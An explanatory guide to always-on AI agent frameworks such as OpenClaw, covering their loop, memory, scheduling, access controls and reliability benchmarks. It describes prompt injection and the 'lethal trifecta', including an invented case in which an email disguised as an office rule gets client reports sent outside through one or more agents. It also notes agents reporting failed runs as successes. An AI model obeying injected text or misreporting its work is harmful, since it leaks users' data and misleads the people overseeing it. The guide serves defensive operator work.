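# Autonomous agent frameworks with memory, scheduled jobs, messaging and browsers: what they can do and how to keep them within bounds

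## How always-on agent frameworks work

An agent framework is software that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and more than one way to start work. Unlike a chatbot, which answers when somebody types, an always-on agent can also start when a timer fires or an email arrives. It keeps notes between conversations, exchanges messages with other agents and uses a web browser, often with nobody watching. People use these agents to sort mail, keep calendars, look things up and prepare reports. One of the most popular frameworks is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. By March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub.

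The operator is the person or team that sets up the agents and is responsible for what they do. The operator has to decide what the agents may read, what they may do and whose text can reach them. Those choices are hard to understand without some idea of how the software works.

### The agent loop and four additions to it

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The framework turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. First, the framework's code assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any relevant files. The model then writes either an answer or a request for a tool, such as a mailbox search. If it requests a tool, the code runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model writes again. The loop continues until the model answers without requesting a tool or the framework ends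 the run.

The model can only request actions such as opening a file or sending a message, and ordinary program code carries them out. That code can also block an action, require a person's approval first or log it, which makes it the natural place to put controls. Tool results enter the same context as the operator's instructions, so a rule the operator wrote last month and a web page the agent just opened reach the model as one run of text.

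A bare loop of this kind saves nothing when it ends, so each session (one conversation or run with its own transcript and context) starts blank. With stored memory, the agent writes notes to disk and the framework puts them into later contexts. These notes can record useful facts, such as a client's preference for phone calls, but they can also contain something false or something a stranger wanted the agent to remember. The agent can then act on it weeks later.

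A scheduler starts the loop without a person. A scheduled job is a stored instruction that starts an agent at a set time, at an interval or on an outside event. A heartbeat is a recurring wake-up in which the agent checks whether anything needs doing. According to The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture*, when an agent seems to act on its own initiative at three in the morning, a timer or outside event has probably started an ordinary turn. Nobody is there during these runs to read the answer or notice that something has gone wrong.

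When agents can message each other, one agent's output becomes another's input. An agent may also start a sub-agent, a separate run that does part of its work. This keeps each context short and can limit the information each run receives. From May 2026, OpenClaw's sub-agents by default received only two of the standing context files, not the persona, user or memory files, according to the release notes *npm openclaw 2026.5.24-beta.2*. But an agent that receives a message cannot reliably tell whether the sender composed it or copied it from a web page unless the framework attaches a provenance mark, a label that records where the text came from.

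The browser adds the most to what an agent can read and do. It can bring any public web page into the agent's context, and it lets the agent click, fill in forms and submit them. Frameworks often run a managed browser with a profile separate from the operator's signed-in one. This protects the operator's accounts, but the agent is still exposed to whatever the pages contain.

### OpenClaw's history and parts

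Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It became Clawdis in December and Clawdbot at the start of January 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then complained about the trademark, and Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. On 14 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project.

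Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026) reported that the project had shipped 106 updates in the 230 days before its pre-release pause, and that the developers considered 2.0 ready for a single operator or team but not for products that serve many separate customers. They described the new shared sessions as a convenience that provides no security boundary. The newest stable release in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) is 2026.11.3, of 10 November. On the same day, the maintainers released 2026.9.37, which keeps the September software and adds security and reliability fixes. Two operators who both run "the current OpenClaw" may therefore have different software, and default settings may change within months.

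OpenClaw runs on the user's machine as a continuous process called the Gateway, which receives messages, starts agent runs and applies the permission settings. People who install it mostly expect a smarter chatbot, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* remarks. According to the May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one Gateway per machine holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and the other chat services. The command line, the web dashboard and the desktop app all connect to it as clients. Phones and other computers can join as nodes, which give the agent access to their camera, screen or location. At that time, the Gateway listened by default only on the machine's internal address, so other computers could not reach it directly. Closing the chat window does not end the agents' work, and killing the process may not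 either, because the operating system can restart the Gateway after a crash.

### One message from arrival to reply

Suppose someone messages an agent on Telegram to ask whether an invoice has come. The Gateway receives the message, works out which session it belongs to and issues a run number before the model reads anything. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* (November 2026 copy) lists the next steps in order.

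The message may first have to wait, because OpenClaw runs only one turn at a time in each session. Two simultaneous runs could act on the same files and corrupt each other's transcript. A queue setting determines whether a message that arrives during a run steers that run, waits for it to finish, is grouped with other waiting messages, or interrupts it. Each run also registers a claim on the transcript before it starts, and the database rejects anything from a run that a newer one has replaced.

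The Gateway then loads the agent's skills (written instructions for particular tasks) and context files into the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the conversation. It also enforces the model's length limit and reserves room for compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

The loop then begins with the model requesting a mailbox search. The framework checks that the request has the right form, and a plugin, which is an add-on to the Gateway, can inspect the request and block it. No other plugin can lift the block. If the request is valid and no plugin blocks it, the tool runs, the framework trims the result if it is too long, and the model reads it. The model then writes that the invoice arrived yesterday.

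The Gateway then builds the reply from the model's text, drops anything the agent has already sent with its own messaging tool, delivers the rest to Telegram and saves the transcript. An agent can also finish with a marker for silence, so that the chat shows nothing. This is useful when a check finds no work, but it would hide a failed run. According to Releasebot, a fix in 2026.11.3 makes the Gateway report an unanswered tool failure, where previously it could end the turn as a success. When a tool has failed and the model has given no answer, OpenClaw can also ask the model for a closing message, instructing it to report the failure and not claim completion. Such an instruction is less reliable than a check in code, so an operator who needs to know whether the invoice was there should look at the tool result.

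Timeout messages can also mislead people, because a timeout reported by the calling program may mean only that it stopped waiting. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gave a default of 30 seconds for that wait and 48 hours for the run itself. The end of the wait did not stop the agent. The September copy keeps that distinction and adds that a run limit of zero means no execution timer.

A heartbeat or scheduled job follows much the same path as a Telegram message. Only the first step differs, because the text comes from a timer's stored instruction and no one is waiting for a reply.

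### Two neighbours

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is the most similar to OpenClaw because it is open source and operators run it on machines they control. It is also the only rival with its own comparison page in the "Why OpenClaw" chapter of OpenClaw's documentation from around the October 2026 release (*v2026.10.1*). That suggests OpenClaw's developers see users choosing between the two, though a comparison written by one of the two projects is a poor basis for that choice.

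OpenAI's dots are the commercial counterpart. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes them as always-on assistants inside ChatGPT and puts Grok Bot and Meta's Muse in the same class. Since November 2026, users can connect one dot to several of their computers and choose which ones it uses for each task. For example, the dot can click through a program on a second laptop and report where the program breaks.

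| | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | OpenAI's dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | OpenClaw Foundation | Nous Research | OpenAI |
| Source code | Open | Open | Closed |
| Who runs the central service | The operator | The operator | OpenAI |
| Can act on the user's own computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row matters most for judging safety. With OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, the operator can read the code, stay on a chosen version and change the settings, but is responsible for getting those settings right. A subscriber to a dot leaves much of that work to OpenAI and must take more on trust. The last row is the same for all three, so buying the service from a company does not by itself keep the agent away from private files.

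### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The loop makes all of these systems vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in material the agent reads as if it were an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from, since everything arrives as a single sequence. His example is an email telling someone's assistant that the owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to another address and then deleted.

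People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something its maker forbids. In prompt injection, the attacker only needs to get text in front of the agent, and the person harmed is usually the user. Developers who confuse the two may dismiss prompt injection as only an embarrassment for the model company.

An injected instruction can make an agent send private data to a stranger if the agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Any tool that can load a web address can send data out in the request, and so can a link that the agent gives the user, once the user clicks it. A single tool may provide all three. One GitHub connector could read issues filed by anyone, open private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

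Willison's post supports its argument with cases and gives no measured rates. He lists 14 products in which he had seen such data theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but they had not found a way to make the model distinguish instructions from content. When an operator connects tools from several sources, no vendor can block that route for the whole collection.

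He also doubts products that claim to catch, say, 95% of attacks. Even a small failure rate matters when an agent runs all day, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a later model may well resist more of them than the models of 2025 did, but an attacker can still send more emails at almost no cost, and an always-on agent will read them.

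The older remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving each program, or here each agent, only the access its task requires. Applied to the trifecta, it means removing at least one of the three parts wherever the work allows. This is easy for an agent that summarises public web pages, because it does not need the client files. It is harder for a mail agent, which has to read private correspondence and can receive messages from anyone who knows the address, so only its ability to send can be restricted.

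Memory, scheduled jobs, messaging and browsers make the full trifecta common, even where nobody planned it. A browser exposes an agent to untrusted content and gives it a way to send data out. Memory collects private details from many conversations and makes them available in each new one, and it can also preserve an injected instruction. An agent with a browser and a memory full of its owner's private details therefore has the trifecta even without access to a mailbox. Messages between agents carry text from an agent that reads outsiders' content to one that holds private files. A scheduler adds none of the three parts, but it repeatedly exposes the agent to new content at hours when no one would see the result.

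### Three agents in a small office

In this invented example, a five-person firm surveys buildings. The office manager is the operator, and she runs one Gateway with three agents on a small computer under the desk.

| Agent | Reads | Can do | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Shared inbox, past correspondence, its notes | Draft and send email, write notes, message the coordinator | Every 30 minutes; when the coordinator asks |
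| Web-research agent | Public web pages, its notes | Browse, fill in forms, write notes, message the coordinator | Every 30 minutes; when the coordinator asks |
| Coordinator | Calendar, client files, its notes, messages from staff and the other agents | Give the others work, post in the office chat, write notes | At 7:00 for the daily briefing; every 30 minutes; when staff write |

After a first afternoon of setup, a busy person might leave three agents running that each make a check, called a heartbeat, every half hour. That adds up to 144 heartbeats a day. If the office is empty from 18:00 to 8:30, 87 of them happen during those hours.

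At 6:30 the mail agent runs and finds two new emails. A client wants to move Thursday's survey to Friday, and a roofing supplier has sent a notice of a new price list that includes a link. The agent notes both. The other two agents find nothing to do and stop without reporting anything.

At 7:00 the scheduled job starts the coordinator with a stored instruction. The coordinator sends two messages, one requesting the overnight mail from the mail agent and one requesting the supplier's prices and the weather at the day's two sites from the web-research agent. The web-research agent opens the supplier's page, which none of the staff has seen, in the managed browser. Once both agents have replied, the coordinator checks the client's request against the calendar. A few minutes later it posts a good briefing: there are two surveys, rain is forecast from eleven, Friday morning is free for the client,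 and the price of slate has gone up.

At 7:50 another email arrives. It begins as an ordinary enquiry about a survey, but further down is a paragraph addressed to whatever assistant handles the mail. The paragraph is worded as an office rule and asks for copies of recent client reports to be sent to an outside address. The mail agent reads the email at the 8:00 check. The model may well recognise the trick, in which case nothing happens. If it does not, the agent can comply because it can read old correspondence and send email, and the reports attached to that correspondence go out shortly after eight. If the agent has also saved the "rule" in its notes, it may follow it again at the 8:30 check. The office manager, who is just arriving, sees only the briefing.

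Suppose she had taken away the mail agent's ability to send. The mail agent might still include the "rule" in its summary to the coordinator, which can open the client files and could ask the web-research agent to paste a report into a form on a website. The reports can get out this way even though the mail agent cannot send, the web-research agent cannot open the client files, and the coordinator reads neither the inbox nor the web. An operator therefore has to look for the trifecta in every group of agents that can pass text to one another, as well as in each agent alone.

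## Choosing work the agents can do reliably

Agents make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. The surveying firm's mail agent could overlook an enquiry, and its coordinator could book a survey for the wrong Friday. Before granting permissions, the office manager has to decide which jobs the agents can finish without help and which mistakes the firm can tolerate. Published tests give her a starting point, but most measure short trials in somebody else's software, and she wants to know how the agents will do over months of work in hers.

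### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task is, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for 16 hours.

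Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is only a rough estimate. The 80% horizon is much shorter. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts it at just over 3. An operator who leaves agents alone overnight wants reliability nearer 99%, but METR doesn't publish a horizon for that level. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

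METR's tasks are also tidier than office work. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress continued on work a program can check, but models remained weaker where the work needed judgment. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

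Task length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If office work follows the same pattern, splitting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces should help a good deal, provided someone checks each piece before the next begins. Splitting the half-hour pieces further would gain little.

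### Scores for a model and scores for a framework

Every agent test measures a model together with the software that runs its loop and supplies its tools. METR calls this software a scaffold and chooses one to suit each model, so its time horizons are closer to what a model can do in favourable conditions than to what it can do in any one framework.

The software around a model can change its score a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, as Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports. An operator who connects the same model to OpenClaw should not expect either score to carry over.

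Tests of always-on frameworks themselves are scarce. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (Roumeliotis and Sapkota, 2026) compares several configurations of a prototype that combines OpenClaw with Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own machine. Performance improved consistently as the researchers made the system more complete, which they take as evidence that abilities such as tool use and lasting memory come from the whole system and not from the model alone. That is a good reason to test the complete setup, but an operator cannot use a prototype benchmark to predict how many heartbeats will go wrong in a month of real mail.

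### Computer use

The surveying firm's agents have to work across email, calendars and websites, and a benchmark of that kind of work gives much lower numbers than METR's. XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 desktop tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one of them, the agent has to follow a guide, gather receipts from a mailbox and a bank site, notice a new email that changes the claim and ask the user about an inconsistency.

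The benchmark has two scores: full completion, which counts only tasks in which everything is right at the end, and a partial score, which gives credit for checkpoints, about 27 per task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at roughly $72 per task. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. The full-completion score is the relevant one for unattended work, because an expense claim with all the right receipts but the wrong total may still earn most of the checkpoints.

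The agents did worse on longer tasks here too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, but none of the models in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The agents could click, type and write code well enough. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Tasks that people found easy were often hard for the agents, so the office manager's own sense of what is simple may mislead her.

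An agent can also cause damage while completing its task. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent published a software project as instructed but included a secret access key that someone had left in a settings file. In another, the agent downloaded 372 MB of audio even though it had seen that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left. An operator who checks only whether the requested result exists would miss both problems.

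OSWorld 2.0 dates from June 2026, and models have improved since. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% full completion and a 53.3% partial score for the larger of its two models, about the same as Opus 4.8. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tests a framework on the same tasks but lets its agents run commands as well as click and type, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of models that used only the screen. A newer benchmark, OS-Omni, covers long tasks on six platforms, including phones. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents in the November OS-Omni study still fell well short of people.

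OpenAI's results on everyday errands look better. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports an overall score of 80% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. OpenAI built the test and graded its own models using criteria that users wrote. A score of 80% does not necessarily mean that the model fully completed 80% of the errands, so it is not comparable with OSWorld 2.0's full-completion figure.

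### What happens in real projects

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed its research staff's everyday tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring a model's training, 35% when launching a training run and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

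People still had a large part in the longer tasks. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*; eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). That figure is a share of successful tasks, whereas the November percentages are shares of all tasks, so the two do not contradict each other. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

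The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from a change in those choices, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). A firm that delegates badly could get worse results from the same model.

Naam uses the OpenAI data and a similar chart from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do in practice. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The numbers depend on his adjustments, and research at an AI company is harder than most office work. But METR also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, so Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate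 what agents do in practice. For a new office task, it is safer to start by assuming that an agent can handle 15 minutes of human work than three or four hours.

With good supervision, agents can take on far larger projects. One skilled engineer, supervising about 50 agent workflows, ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. A port suits agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and the engineer can run both and compare them. By contrast, a building survey has no finished original to compare with. The port also doesn't show how often agents fail when they work alone.

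### How small error rates add up

A long job can fail at any step. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. A 50-step job whose steps each succeed 99% of the time therefore succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). For the whole job to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

Failures also add up across frequent short jobs. The office's 144 heartbeats a day come to 4,320 runs in 30 days. If 99.5% of the runs succeed, about 22 fail. Limiting that to one failure a month would require a success rate of about 99.98%.

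Even the 99.5% success rate may overstate how reliable the agents are. If nine runs in ten find nothing to do and cannot fail, all 22 failures fall among the 432 runs that involve real work, a failure rate of about 5%. The office manager should therefore exclude the empty checks when calculating the success rate. She could also remove some of them. The web-research agent has nothing to look up until the coordinator asks, so its 48 daily checks add chances of failure without benefiting the firm.

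In practice, an agent's errors are correlated across runs of the same task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a job fails for a reason built into the task, it will probably fail again when rerun. A job that has worked for three weeks is more likely to succeed than the average success rate suggests, at least until something in its environment changes.

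Correlated failures may come in one burst, even though the average stays at 22 a month. If the mail service changes its login page at 18:00 on a Friday, the mail agent can fail about 125 times in a row before anyone arrives at 8:30 on Monday. Correlation between errors within a single job can help, because if the errors fall in a few bad runs, more runs finish cleanly than the predicted 60%.

Some benchmarks measure consistency by repeating each question. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. A model with an independent 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about the same (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). An operator who sees a daily job work once has learned little about how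 it will do over a week, so a proper test needs enough runs to show whether the job works consistently.

Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes. If an agent catches and repairs half of its errors in the 50-step job, the effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and the chance of finishing cleanly rises from 60% to about 78%. If it catches nine in ten, the chance is about 95%. Current agents seem to do little of this. In OSWorld 2.0, every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair. Catching a mistake also helps only while it can still be corrected, so it doesn't help once an email has gone to the wrong client.

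Using a second agent to check the first has a similar limit. If the first agent gets 5% of its summaries wrong and the checker catches 90% of the errors, only 0.5% of summaries reach the staff with a mistake. But if both agents run on the same model, they may share a blind spot. If that blind spot causes half of the errors, and the checker misses all of those but catches 90% of the rest, 2.75% of summaries reach the staff with a mistake. A check by ordinary code, such as comparing the date in a reply with the date in the calendar, is less likely to make the same mistake as the model.

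### Sorting the office's tasks

None of these figures measures how often an agent would succeed at the office manager's own jobs, but she can still sort those jobs by what would happen if an agent got them wrong.

1. Split each job until every item ends in a single action. "Handle the mail" becomes sorting messages, drafting replies and sending them.
2. For each action, decide whether the firm can undo it, and how soon it would have to act.
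3. Estimate what a mistake would cost, including something the agent leaves out, and consider how often the job runs.
4. Find a check that takes much less time than the job and does not depend on the agent's own report.

For the last step, she can borrow a method from benchmark design. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, a benchmark whose judge inspects files, screenshots, logs and the agent's recorded actions. In the office, she can likewise check the sent-mail folder and the supplier's own page.

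An agent can work alone if the firm can undo the result, mistakes do little harm and checking is quick. If the action is permanent or expensive but a person can easily check it beforehand, the agent prepares it and a person carries it out. If checking would take about as long as doing the work, a person should do the work, unless a mistake would hardly matter.

| Task | Can the firm undo it? | Likely cost of a mistake | Quick check | Who does it |
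|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming mail into folders | Yes, if the agent deletes nothing | A late reply | Skim the folders once a day | Agent |
| Post the daily briefing | Yes, until the surveyors leave | A wasted trip | Compare site times with the calendar | Agent |
| Look up supplier prices | Yes, until someone uses them in a quote | A loss on the job | Open the supplier's page | Agent; a person checks before quoting |
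| Move a survey to another day | Partly, once the client has made plans | A missed appointment | Read the client's email | Agent proposes, a person confirms |
| Reply to a client | No | A wrong promise or leaked data | Read the draft and its attachments | Agent drafts, a person sends |
| Order materials online | Often not | The price of the order | Read the order before submitting it | Agent prepares, a person submits |
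| Judge from photographs whether a roof is sound | Not once the client has relied on it | A bad purchase and a claim against the firm | None short of repeating the assessment | Surveyor |

An agent that handles email might be equally accurate at sorting and replying, but a wrong reply can't be recalled. Suppose it gets one message in 200 wrong. If 40 emails arrive each working day, it misfiles about one every five working days, and whoever skims the folders moves it back. If it sends 20 replies a day, about two wrong ones go out in a month of 20 working days. This difference justifies having a person read draft replies, and reserving that review time for actions that can't be undone.

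The table also depends on how the results are used. A wrong slate price in the morning briefing costs the firm nothing while people only read it, but it becomes expensive when a surveyor copies it into a quote. If the firm later builds quotes automatically from the web-research agent's notes, looking up prices is no longer a job an agent can do alone.

The office manager should repeat the sorting when she changes the model or the framework, since success rates can double in months, as OpenAI's did between March and October. A better model may justify handing over longer jobs or checking fewer folders. It will also make a wrong email to a client less likely, but she still won't be able to unsend one.

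## Setting who may instruct the agents and what they may use

The office manager has decided that the mail agent will draft replies and a person will send them. But the agent can still send email until she changes its permissions. She has to remove its sending tool, because the model might not follow a written instruction never to send.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* (September 2026 copy) advises operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act and with which tools. The language model comes last, and operators should assume that somebody will manage to manipulate it. According to the project, in most failures "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," with no clever break-in.

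### One trust boundary per Gateway

A trust boundary encloses people who may all use the same powers and see the same data. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per Gateway, so a Gateway can serve either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. It does not support sharing a Gateway among people who might try to harm one another.

Everyone who can message an agent therefore shares its powers. If the coordinator agent can open the firm's salary folder, the newest surveyor can ask it what his colleagues earn. The file server would deny him access to the folder, but the agent opens it with its own access rather than his.

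Session keys and named operator roles do not isolate users from one another. A session key sends a message to the right conversation but doesn't establish who may read that conversation. Named operator roles limit what each teammate's connection can do, but the project describes them as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation. Anyone who can edit the Gateway's configuration files is in effect a trusted operator. Two groups that should not share powers need separate Gateways, preferably under separate operating system accounts or on separate machines. A company that hosts agents for several customers needs a separate Gateway for each customer.

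The five people at the surveying firm can share a Gateway as long as its agents can reach only what all five are allowed to see. If the owner wants a payroll assistant, it should run on a second Gateway. Clients should not have access to any Gateway, even though it would be convenient for them to ask the coordinator about their survey dates.

### Who can talk to the agents

For direct messages, OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* (September 2026 copy) gives four policies.

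| Policy | What happens when a stranger writes | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing (the default) | The stranger gets a code, and the agent ignores the message until the operator approves it | A small team that adds people now and then |
| Allowlist | The Gateway blocks the message and offers no code | A fixed group |
| Open | The agent answers anyone | A public agent with almost no powers |
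| Disabled | The Gateway ignores all direct messages | An agent that takes work only from other agents or a timer |

A pairing code expires after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests. The code shows which account a message came from, but not who wrote it, so the office manager should confirm with the colleague in person or by phone before approving the request. She should also check whether the request is for a sender or a device. OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation used "pairing" both for senders and for devices that join the Gateway, and a paired device can run commands for the agent.

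Groups have separate lists, one that determines which groups the agent accepts and another that can limit who may start it inside a group. The Gateway checks these lists before it checks whether the message mentions the agent, so a stranger cannot get past the sender list by replying to one of the agent's messages. The project advises operators to judge a group by its members. Operators can let anyone in a private room of trusted colleagues start the agent, but they need a sender list for a room that outsiders can join.

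The default settings suit a single user better than a group of five. In the September copy, all direct messages to an agent go into a single session, so that its owner can begin a conversation on a phone and continue it on a laptop. In an office, something one surveyor tells the coordinator in private therefore becomes part of the context it uses to answer another. The operator can give each sender a separate session, and OpenClaw's security audit, a command that checks the configuration, recommends this when it detects several senders. This separates only the conversations, and all five people still share the same tools.

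A sender list also does not control whose text reaches the model. By default, the agent receives quoted messages and earlier parts of a thread even when their authors are not on the list. If a surveyor replies to a client's message and asks the coordinator to deal with it, the coordinator receives the client's text too. OpenClaw can filter out these quotations, but it has no comparable list for the body of an email or a web page that the agent opens with a tool. The 7:50 email with the false office rule would therefore get through even if every chat setting were correct.

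The Gateway saves pairing approvals in a separate file and merges them with the list in the configuration, so the office manager has to check both when somebody leaves the firm. Chat commands that control the agent follow the same lists as ordinary messages unless she sets a separate list for them. If a channel's list is empty or contains the wildcard for everyone, anyone on that channel can in effect give commands.

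A software fault can also make these settings fail. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) records one that made pairing and allowlists ineffective on BlueBubbles, one of the message channels. The maintainers fixed it, but until then the operator's configuration would have looked correct. An easy way to find such a fault is to send a message from an unlisted account after each update.

An operator can also let people make requests without letting them instruct the agent. *How Leave a Nest's CIO caught an outdated slide with his dot*, a customer story from the vendor, OpenAI, describes this arrangement at a Japanese company. Employees who want a higher ChatGPT usage limit reply in a Slack thread. The chief information officer reviews each request and then tells his agent, or "dot", to change the limit. The employees' words may still reach the agent through the thread, but a convincing message alone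 isn't supposed to change anything.

### Control pages left open to the internet

Sender lists cover the chat channels. The operator can also control everything from the Gateway's web page, and in early 2026 thousands of people put that page on the public internet.

In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz of Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, explains how this happened. Many people wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cloud server and set the Gateway to accept outside connections. The software then refused to open the control page over an insecure connection, so they looked for workarounds. Some put a relay in front of the Gateway, which made visitors from the internet appear to be local. Others switched off the check on the visitor's device and relied on a password or token, which could be a single letter because OpenClaw set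 no minimum strength. Versions released before the last name change could run with no password at all, and people kept installing them after the newer version came out.

Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy Gateway and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones bypassed the model and sent commands straight to the Gateway, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped them.

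Several companies have counted exposed OpenClaw instances. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives an early figure, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports one from the security company SecurityScorecard. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* cover later months.

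| Source | Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | 1–27 January 2026 | Almost 1,000 | Distinct instances in Bitsight's general scans |
| Censys | 31 January | More than 21,000 | Publicly exposed instances |
| Cruz | 27 January–8 February | More than 30,000 | Distinct instances in a daily scan made for the purpose |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Early 2026 | 40,214 | Instances, at 28,663 internet addresses |
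| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that answered Censys on that day |
| Bitsight | July copy | About 54,500 | Observations in the ten leading industries |

The rows don't form a trend, because a cumulative count includes a server that ran for one afternoon, while the March figure includes only machines that were live that day. Part of the jump at the end of January came from Bitsight's new scan, though the daily count also rose by 177% between 27 and 28 January. The highest number comes from a forum's copy of a press report, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, which also relies on SecurityScorecard. CyberDesserts says that exposure had fallen sharply by the end of March, at least partly because of the public warnings, but tens of thousands of instances were still reachable.

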